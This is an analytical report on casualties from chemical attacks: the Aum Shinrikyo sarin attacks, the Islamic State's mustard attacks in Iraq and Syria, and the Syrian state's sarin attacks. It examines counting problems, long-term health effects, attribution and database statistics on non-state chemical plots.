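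Little evidence is available for most other hospitals. Bourassa, Paquette-Raynard and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, searched five medical databases for studies of how doctors and rescuers handled chemical casualties. Of 2,301 papers, four met their criteria. All four were about sarin, and the reviewers judged them to have a moderate to high risk of bias. For Tokyo, these papers describe 920 survivors treated on the day, about one in six of the official injured. Even the two papers that cover St. Luke's define mild, moderate and severe slightly differently. The percentages above are reliable for one hospital but are only estimates for everyone else.

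In both Matsumoto and Tokyo, people who reached a hospital alive nearly always survived. Morita and colleagues examined the findings on 264 people who sought treatment in Matsumoto. Hospitals admitted 58 of them, or 22 percent, not far from the share at St. Luke's. According to Vale, all 58 recovered, and the seven people then known to have died did so outside hospital, close to where Aum released the sarin. Yanagisawa and colleagues write that four of the seven died at once when their breathing stopped. In the early Tokyo count, nine of the ten deaths also occurred at the scene.

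*Eighteen cases exposed to sarin in Matsumoto, Japan* (Suzuki, Kohno and colleagues, 1997) describes serious cases at one hospital there. Forty-six people came in with darkened vision, eye pain, vomiting, headaches and trouble breathing. The hospital admitted 18, including 4 in critical condition. Fifteen of the 18 had low blood oxygen or needed extra oxygen.

### Poisoned or only frightened?

Vale reasonably puts quotation marks around "casualties" in his figure of more than 5,000 for Tokyo. After a poison gas attack on a crowded railway, many people who feel unwell will go to hospital as a precaution, and some will have nothing wrong with them.

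Doctors can tell sarin poisoning from fear in most cases that matter. Sarin shrinks the pupils to pinpoints, which fear doesn't do. Rutting and colleagues report pinpoint pupils in every victim who had significant exposure, and Okumura and colleagues call them the most prominent finding on examination at St. Luke's. A blood test can also measure the activity of the enzyme that sarin blocks, which was low in 17 of the 18 patients admitted to Suzuki's hospital. The patients admitted to hospitals were therefore almost certainly poisoned.

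It is unclear how many of the people who went home the same day had been poisoned. Those seen at St. Luke's had mild symptoms, and someone with pinpoint pupils and dim vision for a day has been poisoned even if they needed no treatment. Nobody seems to have published a citywide count of hospital visitors who had no signs of poisoning. Excluding every mild case, which is surely too strict, still leaves roughly a thousand people poisoned in the Tokyo attack. The true number is probably well above that and somewhat below the number who went to hospital.

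People who are worried or only slightly ill also add to the practical harm, because somebody has to examine them. Rutting and colleagues say St. Luke's evaluated 730 people. Only 64 of them came by ambulance. The rest arrived by bus, in private cars or on foot, so the hospital had little warning of how many were coming.

### Rescuers and hospital staff

Both attacks injured people who came to help, and here too the totals depend on how cases were counted. For *Sarin poisoning of a rescue team in the Matsumoto sarin incident* (1997), Nakajima, Sato and colleagues questioned and examined all 52 rescuers who had helped victims and found that sarin had affected 18. One, who had worked in contaminated areas for about five hours, was hospitalized, and the others never saw a doctor. *Unexpected nerve gas exposure in the city of Matsumoto*, which relied on hospital and fire service records, lists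 only 8 people with mild symptoms among 95 rescuers and a duty doctor. Such records miss people who don't report their symptoms, and may well have missed some residents too.

Many more health workers were affected in Tokyo. Thompson, Rehn and colleagues (2014), in *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, give a figure of 245. They blame the delay in identifying the poison and the lack of protective equipment, which meant that staff treated contaminated patients in ordinary clothes. In one report they cite, 13 of the 15 doctors who tried to resuscitate a patient developed symptoms, and 6 needed an antidote. Bourassa and colleagues list 110 affected staff at St. Luke's alone. They also mention a woman who gave heart massage to a victim at the scene and arrived at St. Luke's in cardiac arrest herself.

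Most of the 245 injured staff had mild injuries. But they outnumbered all the people officially counted as injured in the Matsumoto attack, and the other victims depended on them.

### The ten-year survey of Tokyo survivors

Doctors at first expected nearly everyone to recover. Morita and colleagues reported that almost all symptoms in Matsumoto cleared quickly and that most people had no lasting effects. Studies of the Tokyo victims found that most people's symptoms were gone within a month. Sugiyama and colleagues studied what happened to the rest.

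The data come from the Recovery Support Center, a non-profit organisation that has offered survivors a yearly health check since 2000. Everyone who came filled in a list of 34 symptoms (14 physical, 8 eye-related and 12 psychological) and a standard questionnaire about trauma. The researchers used the answers from 2000 to 2009, 5 to 14 years after the attack. At least once in that period, 747 people took part, 412 men and 335 women. Their average age at the time of the attack was 37. Turnout varied between 236 and 431 a year.

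Eye complaints changed little between 2000 and 2009. In the first year, 79 percent of participants said their eyes tired easily, and in the last, 78 percent did. Throughout the period, between 60 and 70 percent had blurred vision and more than half had trouble focusing. General fatigue affected 67.5 percent in 2000 and 68.9 percent in 2009. Between 40 and 50 percent reported headaches or dizziness. About 40 percent reported numb limbs when the centre added a question about them in 2007. Around 40 percent kept having memories of the attack or feared places connected with it.

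The trauma questionnaire has 22 questions about reliving an event, avoiding reminders of it and feeling constantly on edge, with a maximum score of 88. Sugiyama and colleagues counted a score of 25 or more as a post-traumatic stress response, and 35.1 percent of participants reached it over the ten years. The rate was 28.4 percent for men and 43.3 percent for women. After adjustment for the other factors, women had 1.7 times the risk of men, and people in their sixties or older had 1.9 times the risk of those under 30.

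The paper isn't quite consistent on whether this improved. Its results give 35.1 percent as the rate for the whole period, but its discussion gives that figure for the fifth year and 25.8 percent for the fourteenth, which would be a fall of about a quarter. The statistical model, which adjusts for age and sex, showed no significant change over time, and the authors conclude that the passing years did not reduce the risk. The published margin of error, 33.9 to 36.2 percent, also looks too narrow, since for a simple sample of 747 people it would be about 32 to 39. The evidence that symptoms didn't decline is therefore stronger for eyes than for trauma.

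### How far the survey can be trusted

The study covers only 12 percent of the survivors, all of whom chose to take part. The victims had nothing in common except the trains they took, so nobody could compile a full list and invite them all, and the centre had no contact with 76 percent of survivors. People whose eyes still hurt had much more reason to attend a yearly check-up for sarin victims than people who felt fine by April 1995, so the study probably overrepresents survivors with lasting symptoms.

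This could also hide a real improvement. If people stop coming once they recover, those who remain will look equally ill every year. More than a quarter of the participants came only once. Sugiyama and colleagues found no significant difference in trauma scores in the fourteenth year between people who had attended many earlier check-ups and people who had attended few. That is mildly reassuring about those who dropped out, but the comparison didn't include people who never came.

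If the survey's figure is accurate, 35.1 percent of the 747 participants, or about 260 people, had a stress response. The rate among all 6,213 survivors was then about 4 percent if nobody else had one, or 35.1 percent, about 2,200 people, if the participants were typical. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, and the survey alone can't narrow the range much.

Other weaknesses make it harder to tell whether sarin caused the symptoms. All the symptoms were self-reported, and no doctor examined the eyes or tested the nerves for this study. The researchers didn't know how much sarin each person had breathed in, so they couldn't check whether the most exposed people were the most ill. They also had no comparison group, and instead quote a national survey in which 2.3 percent of Japanese men in their forties reported blurred vision. The difference between that and the 60 to 70 percent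 in this study is too large to dismiss, but people answer differently when they are filling in a form about a poison gas attack they survived.

### Other studies of lasting illness

Matsumoto offers a better test because the victims lived in one neighbourhood and could be found again. Nakajima, Ohta and colleagues (1999), in *Sequelae of Sarin Toxicity at One and Three Years After Exposure*, returned there and compared victims with neighbours who had not been ill. After one year, 58 of the 1,237 people who replied had symptoms associated with sarin, such as tired eyes, blurred vision and fatigue. After three years, 46 of 836 did.

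These shares are much smaller than those in the Tokyo survey. If all 58 were among the 471 original victims, about 12 percent of victims still had symptoms after a year, or somewhat more if some of the sick didn't reply. There is still evidence that sarin caused the symptoms. Nearly all of them were more common among victims than among their neighbours, and the people who were still ill after a year had shown lower enzyme activity in their blood soon after the attack. A reasonable guess is that sarin left a minority of its victims with lasting complaints, and that this minority was more likely to attend the Tokyo check-ups.

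The figures for trauma show a similar gap. Yanagisawa and colleagues put post-traumatic stress disorder at under 8 percent after five years, against 35.1 percent in the survey by Sugiyama and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, because the survey used a questionnaire score that identifies people who may have the disorder. Sugiyama and colleagues say they cannot diagnose it.

It is harder to tell whether the poison or the terror caused the lasting symptoms. Yokoyama, Araki and colleagues (1998), in *Chronic neurobehavioral effects of Tokyo subway sarin poisoning*, gave nine tests of mental and physical performance to 18 Tokyo patients and 18 unexposed people, six to eight months after the attack. The patients did worse on only one, a timed task of matching symbols to digits. Nishiwaki and colleagues (2001) tested rescue workers and police officers about three years after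 the attack. The more heavily exposed they had been, the worse they did at repeating numbers backwards, even after allowing for symptoms of trauma. This is probably the best evidence that sarin directly damaged the nervous system, though other tests in the study gave unclear results.

The Institute of Medicine's *Gulf War and Health* (2004), an American review for veterans who may have encountered sarin in Iraq, assessed the evidence from both Japanese attacks. It found "limited/suggestive" evidence that people who fall ill immediately after exposure can have long-term neurological effects, but too little evidence to judge whether people without immediate symptoms can. It also cited research on military trainees showing that merely believing one has been exposed to chemical weapons can cause anxiety and depression. More recently, NIEHS, the US institute for environmental health, reported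 on a government review that gave sarin its highest hazard rating for the first seven days after exposure. Outside experts also accepted the review's conclusions about longer-term effects.

Illness caused by fear is still real, and someone who can't board a train fourteen years after an attack has been harmed, whatever the mechanism. But if fear caused much of the lasting harm, the amount of harm would depend less on the sarin's quality.

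Kikuchi (2016), in *Long-term neurological complication caused by sarin*, found that eye strain, fatigue and dizziness were common complaints after both attacks, and noted reports of symptoms that appeared only after some time. In a 2021 review for the Japanese health ministry, Yokoyama found 51 papers on the health of the Tokyo victims. Of these, 33 dealt with effects from months to 20 years after the attack, but most covered only a few people and more than half concentrated on trauma. He concluded that a large study was still needed.

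It may be too late to compile a good record of the victims' injuries and treatment. Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues wanted the government to organise long-term monitoring in their 1998 paper, *The Tokyo subway sarin attack*. In 2021 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported that no one had compiled a detailed record of who was hurt, where, and what treatment they received. Okumura, who was an emergency doctor at St. Luke's on the day of the Tokyo attack, led a government-funded project to save the remaining records. His team wrote to 39 hospitals and heard back from 14. None of the 12 university hospitals replied, and some hospitals had already begun throwing patient files away.

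## What the Islamic State's mustard attacks did to people

The Islamic State's best-documented mustard attacks killed three people, all of them children, and injured between about 900 and several thousand. The range is wide mainly because published injury counts for one attack, on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu, differ several-fold.

The quality of the evidence varies between attacks. After some, laboratories found signs of mustard in the victims' blood, while after others an expert had to rely on photographs, videos and descriptions. Tests can identify the agent but not who fired it, so investigators had to determine that separately.

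### Makhmour and Gwer, August 2015

On 11 August 2015, mortar rounds hit Kurdish positions at Makhmour and Gwer, two frontline towns south-west of Erbil, the capital of Iraq's Kurdish region. The ministry in charge of the peshmerga, the region's armed forces, said that about 50 rounds landed and 37 of them released white dust and black liquid. The ministry put the number of exposed fighters at 35, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. The press reports mention no deaths.

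The ministry said that blood samples and an examination of the injuries showed "signatures of sulfur mustard", according to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site. The ministry's own forces were fighting the Islamic State, so an outside test is stronger evidence. The OPCW helped the Iraqi government investigate, and its laboratory tests were also positive. DW reported the result under the headline *Tests show 'IS' used mustard gas in Iraq* (2016), but the tests could not show who had used the gas. VOA, an American broadcaster, noted that the OPCW blamed no one.

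The case against the Islamic State therefore rests on the Kurdish authorities, an unnamed diplomat and the circumstances. The circumstances are fairly persuasive, because the fighters fell ill during a battle with the group. A later OPCW report on Syria (2024) also mentions an incident on the same date in which investigators found impure mustard, but it doesn't give the location.

### Marea, August and September 2015

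Marea is a town in northern Syria, 25 kilometres from the Turkish border. In August 2015 rebel groups held it and the Islamic State was trying to take it. On the morning of 21 August, about 50 projectiles hit the town in an hour and a half. One landed inside the house of a couple with a three-year-old daughter and a newborn baby.

The OPCW (2015) interviewed the parents in early September. The family had felt nothing at first and had washed themselves. About an hour later they started vomiting, and their eyes and skin turned red and painful. They passed through three Syrian hospitals before reaching a neighbouring country, where the parents went into intensive care and the children were taken to two other hospitals. The daughter went home after a few days, but the baby died. Eighteen days after the attack, the parents still had burns and hoarse voices.

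Two laboratories found signs of mustard in the parents' blood, and the OPCW said "with the utmost confidence" that at least these two people had been exposed. It said mustard had very likely killed the baby. The death certificate gave the cause as a bacterial infection brought on by chemical poisoning, and nobody carried out an autopsy.

The number of other victims is less clear. The director of Marea's hospital, a nurse, told investigators by audio call that the hospital had treated 85 patients over four days, a fifth of them severe cases. But his figures from the hospital register for 21 to 26 August cover only 43 people. The OPCW published both numbers without explaining the difference.

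Attribution is firmer for this attack than for the ones in Iraq ten days earlier. The United Nations reported that the joint UN and OPCW panel held the Islamic State responsible because it found no other party with the ability, motive and means to use mustard in Marea that day. The panel reasoned by elimination, but it was independent and had the laboratory results.

A second attack hit the town around noon on 1 September. Witnesses told the OPCW (2022) that almost 90 percent of the town's civilians had already fled, but the hospital still admitted 51 people between 3 and 5 September, 11 of them children, all diagnosed with "chemical irritation". The OPCW later put the number at 55 for the first five days of the month. Some of them may have fallen ill in a smaller incident on the night of 3 September, which affected about eight people. Investigators could not establish whether that incident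 was a chemical attack. The records show no deaths from either incident.

Most of these patients had mild injuries. The hospital director said in 2015 that only two of the 52 cases he knew of were moderate, with blisters, and that all 52 came from contact with the agent after the attack (secondary contamination). A toxicologist who studied the case for the 2024 investigation agreed that only people who had touched the substance had received a high exposure. The toxicologist worked from hospital records, photographs, videos and anonymous accounts by 21 people, 11 of whom had symptoms.

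A few people fared much worse. The OPCW lists four injured rescuers, whose symptoms included severe burns, blisters and loss of consciousness. One rescuer developed blisters on his thigh and foot after helping to clear a projectile from a roof, and a photograph taken in 2023 still shows darkened skin on the foot. Another resident escaped the shelling unharmed, came home the next day to clean the house, and developed blisters the day after that.

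Some patients had itching all over their bodies, a symptom mustard doesn't usually cause. The toxicologist thought impurities in the agent were the likely reason. If so, impurities can cause symptoms of their own.

The OPCW found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Islamic State had fired the mustard. International fact-finders commonly use this standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The investigators reviewed more than 20,000 files and 29 witness statements, and traced the fire to areas the group controlled. But they couldn't visit Marea, residents had buried or disposed of the projectiles, and by the time of the interviews some witnesses had trouble telling the September attack from the one in August. The conclusion still looks sound, since no other party in the area appears to have had both mustard and a reason to fire it at the town.

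### Taza Khurmatu, March 2016

On 8 March 2016, the Islamic State fired rockets at Taza Khurmatu, a small, mostly Shia Turkmen town south of Kirkuk in northern Iraq. The fullest investigation was by UNITAD, a UN team set up to gather evidence of the group's crimes in Iraq. Its summary of findings, *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, reports that at least 27 of the rockets contained sulfur mustard, that two children died, and that thousands of residents sought treatment for symptoms consistent with a blister agent.

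Counts of the injured differ here for much the same reason as in Tokyo. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, an account of a UNITAD briefing, describes the thousands as injured, while the summary says only that they sought treatment. According to VICE News, the district head said soon after the attack that more than 800 people were wounded and one child was dead. He may have spoken before everyone had come forward, but the later total may also include people who went to a clinic out of fear. The published figures don't separate severe cases from mild ones, so "at least several hundred injured" is about the most they can reliably support.

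The evidence about who gave the order is strongest for the Taza attack. According to UN News, UNITAD said that the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, personally ordered the attack to cause as many casualties as possible. The group's own records showed that he had authorised chemical weapons and approved bonuses for the fighters who used them. Outsiders can't check most of this because UNITAD's full report, which it gave to Iraq's Supreme Judicial Council in October 2023, is confidential.

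UNITAD also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers acted with genocidal intent towards the Shia Turkmen. It called its legal findings preliminary and said investigators would have to examine the attack together with the group's other killings of Shias before concluding that the attack may amount to genocide.

Seven years after the attack, UNITAD's head, Christian Ritscher, visited Taza and found survivors "still deeply impacted" (AP, 2023). An Iraqi judge working on the case listed cancer, skin disease, miscarriages, deformities in embryos, chronic illness and trauma among the effects. Some of these are medically plausible. The OPCW notes that mustard can alter DNA and may raise the long-term risk of cancer, particularly in the airways. But people in any town get cancer and have miscarriages, and the judge was describing a court case. To show that the attack caused these illnesses,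 researchers would have to compare Taza with a similar town that wasn't attacked.

### Qayyara, autumn 2016

Iraqi forces retook Qayyara, 60 kilometres south of Mosul, in August 2016. The Islamic State still held positions a few kilometres to the north. Projectiles that struck the town on 21 September, 6 October and 10 October left people with chemical burns. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed 15 residents, counted at least seven injured men and reported no deaths.

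The first projectile landed in a family's garden and injured two members of the family and two policemen who came to help remove it. The other three victims rode away on motorbikes that had been parked close to where the later projectiles fell, and developed burns where their skin touched the bikes. One said the pain kept him from sleeping for more than an hour at a time, and another couldn't walk for three days.

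Doaa, a five-year-old girl, was probably another victim. Global News' *Chemical attacks by Islamic State on the rise, UN says* (2016) reports that she was playing outside when a rocket landed in a neighbour's garden. Weeks later the skin on her legs, arms and neck was black and hard, and she was still in severe pain.

No laboratory confirmed the agent in these cases. Keith Ward, an independent expert on chemical warfare agents, studied the photographs, videos and victims' accounts for Human Rights Watch. He judged that the smell, burning eyes and delayed blisters were consistent with exposure to low levels of a blister agent, and that "some pure or degraded form" of sulfur mustard may have been present. He said a more definite answer would need samples of soil, water and tissue. His assessment leaves open whether the agent was pure or degraded, since contact with a small amount of pure agent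 would also be a low level of exposure.

The US-led coalition tested munitions that hit an airbase near Qayyara on 20 September, the day before the garden attack, and found no mustard. This result doesn't contradict the blisters in the town, but it is a good reason not to assume that every suspicious projectile contained mustard.

Residents and a US embassy staff member blamed the Islamic State. They were very likely right, because Iraqi forces controlled the town and the group was firing at military positions there. Some residents also believed the group wanted to drive them back into its own territory, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm this.

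### Flight, contaminated homes and crowded clinics

If the early counts are roughly right, far more people fled Taza than were wounded there. VICE News reported that nearly half of the town's 30,000 residents fled, or close to 15,000 people, while the district head put the number of wounded at just over 800. The extent of the harm depends a good deal on how many residents returned and how soon, but the reports were published too soon to cover this.

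In Marea it is harder to tell how many people fled because of mustard. According to press accounts collected by the OPCW, more than 3,000 families left the countryside north of Aleppo in August 2015, when the Islamic State was also attacking with car bombs and ordinary shells. But the hospital director said that most of the town's population left after the first chemical attack. Their departure almost certainly reduced the number of casualties in September, so the count of 55 patients is a poor guide to the harm the same attack would have done if the town had been full.

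Some Marea residents returned after two or three months to find their homes contaminated, with stained walls that they had to scrub and repaint. Investigators could still take samples from such stains in 2021. In Qayyara, the refinery worker's family washed his clothes twice and then burned them because the smell would not go away.

The field hospital in Marea had four emergency beds and no ambulances. It admitted 22 chemical casualties on 3 September, 16 the next day and 13 the day after. Fighting nearby had already forced its doctors to move somewhere safer, leaving emergency nurses and evacuation guards. After the August attack, the hospital had received a tent where staff in protective clothing could undress and wash patients before bringing them inside.

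Hospitals in Iraq struggled to recognise mustard injuries. Doctors first thought chlorine had injured the café victims in Qayyara, and a hospital in Erbil cleaned the men's wounds and sent them home. Large blisters appeared the next day, and the doctors changed their diagnosis. Mustard injuries are easy to misdiagnose because symptoms appear late. Reuters' *IS militants have launched several chemical attacks on Qayyara in last months* (2016) reports that another victim, Sirhan Awwad, had to travel to Baghdad because staff at the local clinic said they couldn't treat his type of burn.

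### Totals that mix mustard with chlorine

The Islamic State also used chlorine, an industrial chemical that irritates the lungs and is much easier to get than mustard. Overall figures for its chemical attacks usually combine the two. For example, UNITAD's count of at least 13 attacks in Iraq includes Taza and 12 others in which UNITAD says the group "may have" used chlorine and sulfur mustard. UNITAD also had unconfirmed reports of 35 more attacks, but neither number can be used as a count of mustard attacks.

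VICE News reported at the time that the attackers at Taza might have used both chemicals. UNITAD identified mustard in at least 27 of the 42 projectiles, which leaves the contents of up to 15 uncertain, so some of the people who sought treatment may have been suffering from something other than mustard.

Other incidents are too poorly documented to add to a total. Human Rights Watch (2017) had first responders' accounts of two chemical attacks on peshmerga forces in March 2016, and described another reported attack in Mosul a year later. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, the Islamic State also blew up a sulfur plant near Mosul in October 2016, and the smoke left civilians and soldiers with breathing difficulties. They were harmed by a chemical release, but not by sulfur mustard, despite the similar name.

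### Why few deaths are normal for mustard

The low death toll is weak evidence that the mustard was poor, because blister agents of any quality kill few of the people they injure. According to the OPCW, most deaths from mustard come from complications after the inhaled agent has damaged the lungs.

The usual comparison is with the First World War, when armies fired mustard from state arsenals at enormous numbers of soldiers. A commonly quoted rough estimate is that about 2 or 3 of every 100 British and American mustard casualties died. At that rate, a few dozen casualties could easily include no deaths, so a death toll of zero in a group that small means little.

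| Attack | Deaths | Injured | Deaths per 100 injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makhmour and Gwer, August 2015 | none reported | 35 | 0 |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | 1 | 43 to 85 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Taza Khurmatu, March 2016 | 2 | 800 to several thousand | 0.25 or less |
| Qayyara, September and October 2016 | none reported | at least 7 | 0 |

Take the 35 fighters at Makhmour and Gwer. If each had a 3 percent chance of dying, and the chances were independent, the probability that all of them would survive was

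0.97³⁵ ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. At 2 percent it was about one in two. An army's mustard could easily have produced the same result.

The attacks other than Taza together killed one person among roughly 140 to 180 casualties. At the wartime rate, about three to five would have died. The difference is only a few deaths and has ordinary explanations. Most of the September patients in Marea had mild symptoms, and doctors now have antibiotics, which they lacked in 1918.

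Taza is the only attack where deaths fell far below the wartime rate. At that rate, 16 to 24 of the 800 injured would have died, but only two children did. However, wartime figures count soldiers who were ill enough for a medical unit to record them, while the figures for Taza may include anyone who went to a clinic with sore eyes. If only 100 of the 800 had injuries that an army doctor would have recorded, two deaths would match the wartime rate. In Marea, the toxicologist inferred from the patients' unusual symptoms that the mustard was impure, and that inference did not depend on the number of deaths.

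## Whether poor quality explains the low death tolls

The impurity of Aum's sarin may partly explain why it killed few of the people it injured. But the number of deaths in a chemical attack also depends on how the attackers delivered the agent, the setting, the victims' medical care, and chance. The records of a few attacks are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

The problem mostly concerns sarin, because blister agents of any quality kill few people.

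### More causes than attacks

Suppose, very generously, that someone could score every sarin attack for its product (Q), delivery (L), setting (S) and medical care (M), and that the number of deaths (D) followed a simple rule:

ln D = a + bQ + cL + dS + eM + chance

The logarithm, ln, means that each cause multiplies the number of deaths rather than adding to it. The letters a to e stand for unknown numbers, and people argue about b because it measures how much quality matters. Aum's two large attacks, in Matsumoto and Tokyo, supply two equations, but solving for five unknowns takes at least five, even if chance played no part. Infinitely many combinations of values therefore fit both attacks perfectly, and b is large in some and zero in others.

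Records of more attacks would help separate the effects of a poor product from those of crude delivery only if the two problems varied independently, and they tend not to. A group that works in secret with unsuitable staff is likely to have both, as Aum did.

Chance also matters more when the numbers are small. If the deaths in Tokyo had been independent events with an expected total of 13, identical attacks would have killed between 6 and 20 people about 19 times out of 20. The 8 deaths in Matsumoto fall within that range. The true range is wider because the deaths were not independent, since people in the same carriage faced the same danger. One attack isn't enough to estimate how much wider.

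It is circular to infer from the low death toll that the sarin was of poor quality, and then to use that poor quality to explain the low death toll. The evidence about quality has to come from another source, such as the patients' unusual symptoms in Marea.

### Two attacks with a state's sarin

The obvious way to test how much quality matters is to compare Aum's attacks with attacks by a state. Syria's civil war provides two. On 21 August 2013, sarin-filled rockets hit Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta* (Alhaffar, Zarzar and colleagues, 2026) puts the deaths at over 1,300 but notes that the exact number differs between reports. On 4 April 2017, aircraft attacked Khan Shaykhun, a town of about 16,000 people in the north-west. *Acute Health Effects and Outcome Following Sarin Gas Attacks in Khan Shaykhun* (Alsaleh,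 Elsafti Elsaeidy and colleagues, 2022) cites the opposition's health authority for a toll of at least 74 dead and more than 557 injured.

Western governments blamed the Syrian state for Ghouta, and the joint UN and OPCW panel blamed it for Khan Shaykhun, where chemical markers linked the sarin to the state's stockpile. Syria denied both attacks.

| Attack | Attacker | Deaths | Injured | Medical care |
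|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum | 8 | about 140 to 660 | city hospitals |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum | 13 | more than 5,800 | large city hospitals |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Syrian state | over 1,300 | thousands | volunteers and crowded field hospitals |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syrian state | at least 74 | more than 557 | small hospitals, some short of drugs |

Ghouta had about 100 times as many deaths as Tokyo, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the quality of the sarin, because everything else in the table differs too. In Ghouta, a state at war fired rockets into suburbs whose health services had already suffered two years of fighting, while in Tokyo a sect attacked commuters in one of the richest cities in the world.

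The death tolls of the two state attacks also differ greatly. Ghouta had nearly 18 times as many deaths as Khan Shaykhun, which had fewer than six times as many as Aum's attack in Tokyo. The ratio between the two attacks with a state's sarin is therefore about three times the ratio between Khan Shaykhun and Tokyo. The quality of the Syrian sarin may have changed between 2013 and 2017. The link to the stockpile shows where the sarin came from, but not how pure it was when it was used, and neither study of the victims measured its quality. Anyone who attributes the gap between Tokyo and Ghouta to quality needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the gap between Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun.

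Some evidence from within a single attack suggests that factors other than the agent's quality matter. Alhaffar and colleagues interviewed 14 Ghouta survivors in early 2025, after the fall of the Assad government made the area accessible. Those who had been closer to where the rockets fell generally described worse symptoms, both at the time and years later. The survivors were presumably exposed to much the same sarin, so its quality can't account for the difference between them. But the interviews can't show how much of the difference between Ghouta and Tokyo is also due to factors other than quality. Alhaffar and colleagues warn that people may misremember events after so long, that no doctor examined the survivors for the study, and that its design can't establish causes.

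### What the survivors' care can show

Medical care in Ghouta was largely improvised. Nearly all of the 14 survivors said there had been no official warning, and five realised what was happening only when they saw how their neighbours reacted. All of them used household items as masks. Neighbours and volunteer drivers took the injured to field hospitals, which soon had more patients than they could handle. Some clinics had stocked an antidote after earlier attacks, but only eight of the 14 mentioned anyone giving or receiving it.

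Judging by the evidence from Khan Shaykhun, better care seems unlikely to have saved many of the dead. The nearest hospital had 26 beds and three doctors, one of them a gynaecologist, and it received 55 patients. It lacked one of the standard drugs for nerve agent poisoning. Alsaleh and colleagues describe 17 patients with complete records. All 17 survived, 13 went home within a day, and only two needed a ventilator.

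These 17 recoveries are encouraging for doctors in poor hospitals, but they are weak evidence about the death toll. People who died at the scene never became patients, and Alsaleh and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their results. The sample is also very small. Of everyone counted as killed or injured in the attack, about 12 percent died. If 17 people each had an independent 12 percent chance of dying, the probability that all of them would survive was

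0.88¹⁷ ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. So the hospital's perfect record would not be very surprising even if its patients had been as likely to die as the average victim.

In Tokyo, too, people who reached a hospital alive nearly always recovered. Treatment may have saved them, or most people who lived long enough to arrive may have been able to survive with little treatment. Both are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from the hospital records how many people treatment saved.

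Comparing deaths with injuries doesn't solve these problems, because the result again depends on who counts as injured. Khan Shaykhun had about 13 deaths per hundred injured, against 0.2 in Tokyo, a ratio of roughly 60 to 1. But the Khan Shaykhun count may have missed people with mild symptoms, such as sore eyes, because the town was under air attack. Counting only the 984 moderate cases in Tokyo lowers the ratio to about 10 to 1, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the Khan Shaykhun count surely includes some mild cases.

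### The record of non-state plots

Counting all known attacks is one way to avoid relying on a few famous ones. Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, write that many experts thought the Tokyo attack would soon inspire imitators, while others expected terrorists to stay with conventional weapons. They found that neither prediction had fully come true. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, later complained that most scholarship in the field still rested on theorizing or a handful of prominent cases.

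Gupta and colleagues used the POICN database (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors) to find out how often chemical plots had led to an attack. The database covers attacks and plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and is run by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The researchers left out "protoplots", which showed too little sign of a real intention to get a weapon, and cases where someone apparently had a chemical only to make threats. That left 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent.

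| Stage reached | Number | Share of plots | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 100% | – |
| Agent used | 214 | 55% | 100% |
| At least 100 casualties | 11 | 3% | 5% |

More than half of the recorded plots led to the use of a chemical, which suggests that the skill barrier is not nearly impassable. But only about one use in 20 caused 100 or more casualties. The true rate would probably lie between 3 and 9 percent if the uses were independent samples from a stable process, but they aren't independent, because a few groups carried out many of them. Binder (2025), reviewing START's newer database in *Foundational Datasets*, attributes the three main surges in attacks to Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State. Matsumoto, Tokyo and Taza Khurmatu are presumably three of the 11 large attacks, so two of these groups would account for more than a quarter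 of them.

### What the rates hide

The 214 uses involved very different chemicals and aims. Aum's murder of the Osaka employee did exactly what Asahara wanted, but a table like this would count it among the 203 uses with fewer than 100 casualties. A low rate of large attacks therefore reflects modest aims as well as modest skill. It also doesn't measure the rate for nerve agents alone, because the figures combine them with every other poison that an ideologically motivated group has used.

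The share of recorded events that were attacks also varies by type of group. Binder's figures, which cover all CBRN weapons, list 22 events involving right-wing groups, of which 2 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 22 involving anti-abortion activists, all of which were attacks. The overall rate of 55 percent doesn't describe either group. Some anti-abortion activists probably also made plans that came to nothing and that nobody heard about.

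Unreported plots could change the rates a good deal. The databases draw only on public sources, and Binder thinks there may be many more cases in which people considered a CBRN attack, dropped the idea and used conventional weapons instead. If another 387 chemical plots went unrecorded and none led to an attack, the share of plots ending in use would fall from 55 to 28 percent. Uses are harder to hide than plans, but some are probably missing too, particularly in countries with little independent reporting.

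START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers only ideologically motivated incidents, so it leaves out other crimes. Binder's team has begun a separate list of criminal cases, and its first 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of the large casualty counts were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference. These cases suggest that the rarity of large terrorist attacks doesn't fully measure how hard it is to hurt many people with chemicals.

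The casualty category used by Gupta and colleagues combines deaths and injuries, which makes it nearly useless for explaining why few people died. An attack that killed 100 people and one that gave 100 people headaches would each count once. Binder reports deaths and injuries separately. His data cover 284 attacks and attempted attacks from 1990 to 2024, across all CBRN types, in which 546 people are known to have died from the agents' effects. The average of about two deaths per attack is misleading, because only 65 attacks, or 23 percent, are known to have killed anyone that way (his report prints 31.3 percent, which doesn't match its own count). In another 28, the number of deaths is unknown. Even if all 28 were deadly, two-thirds of the attacks killed nobody that way.

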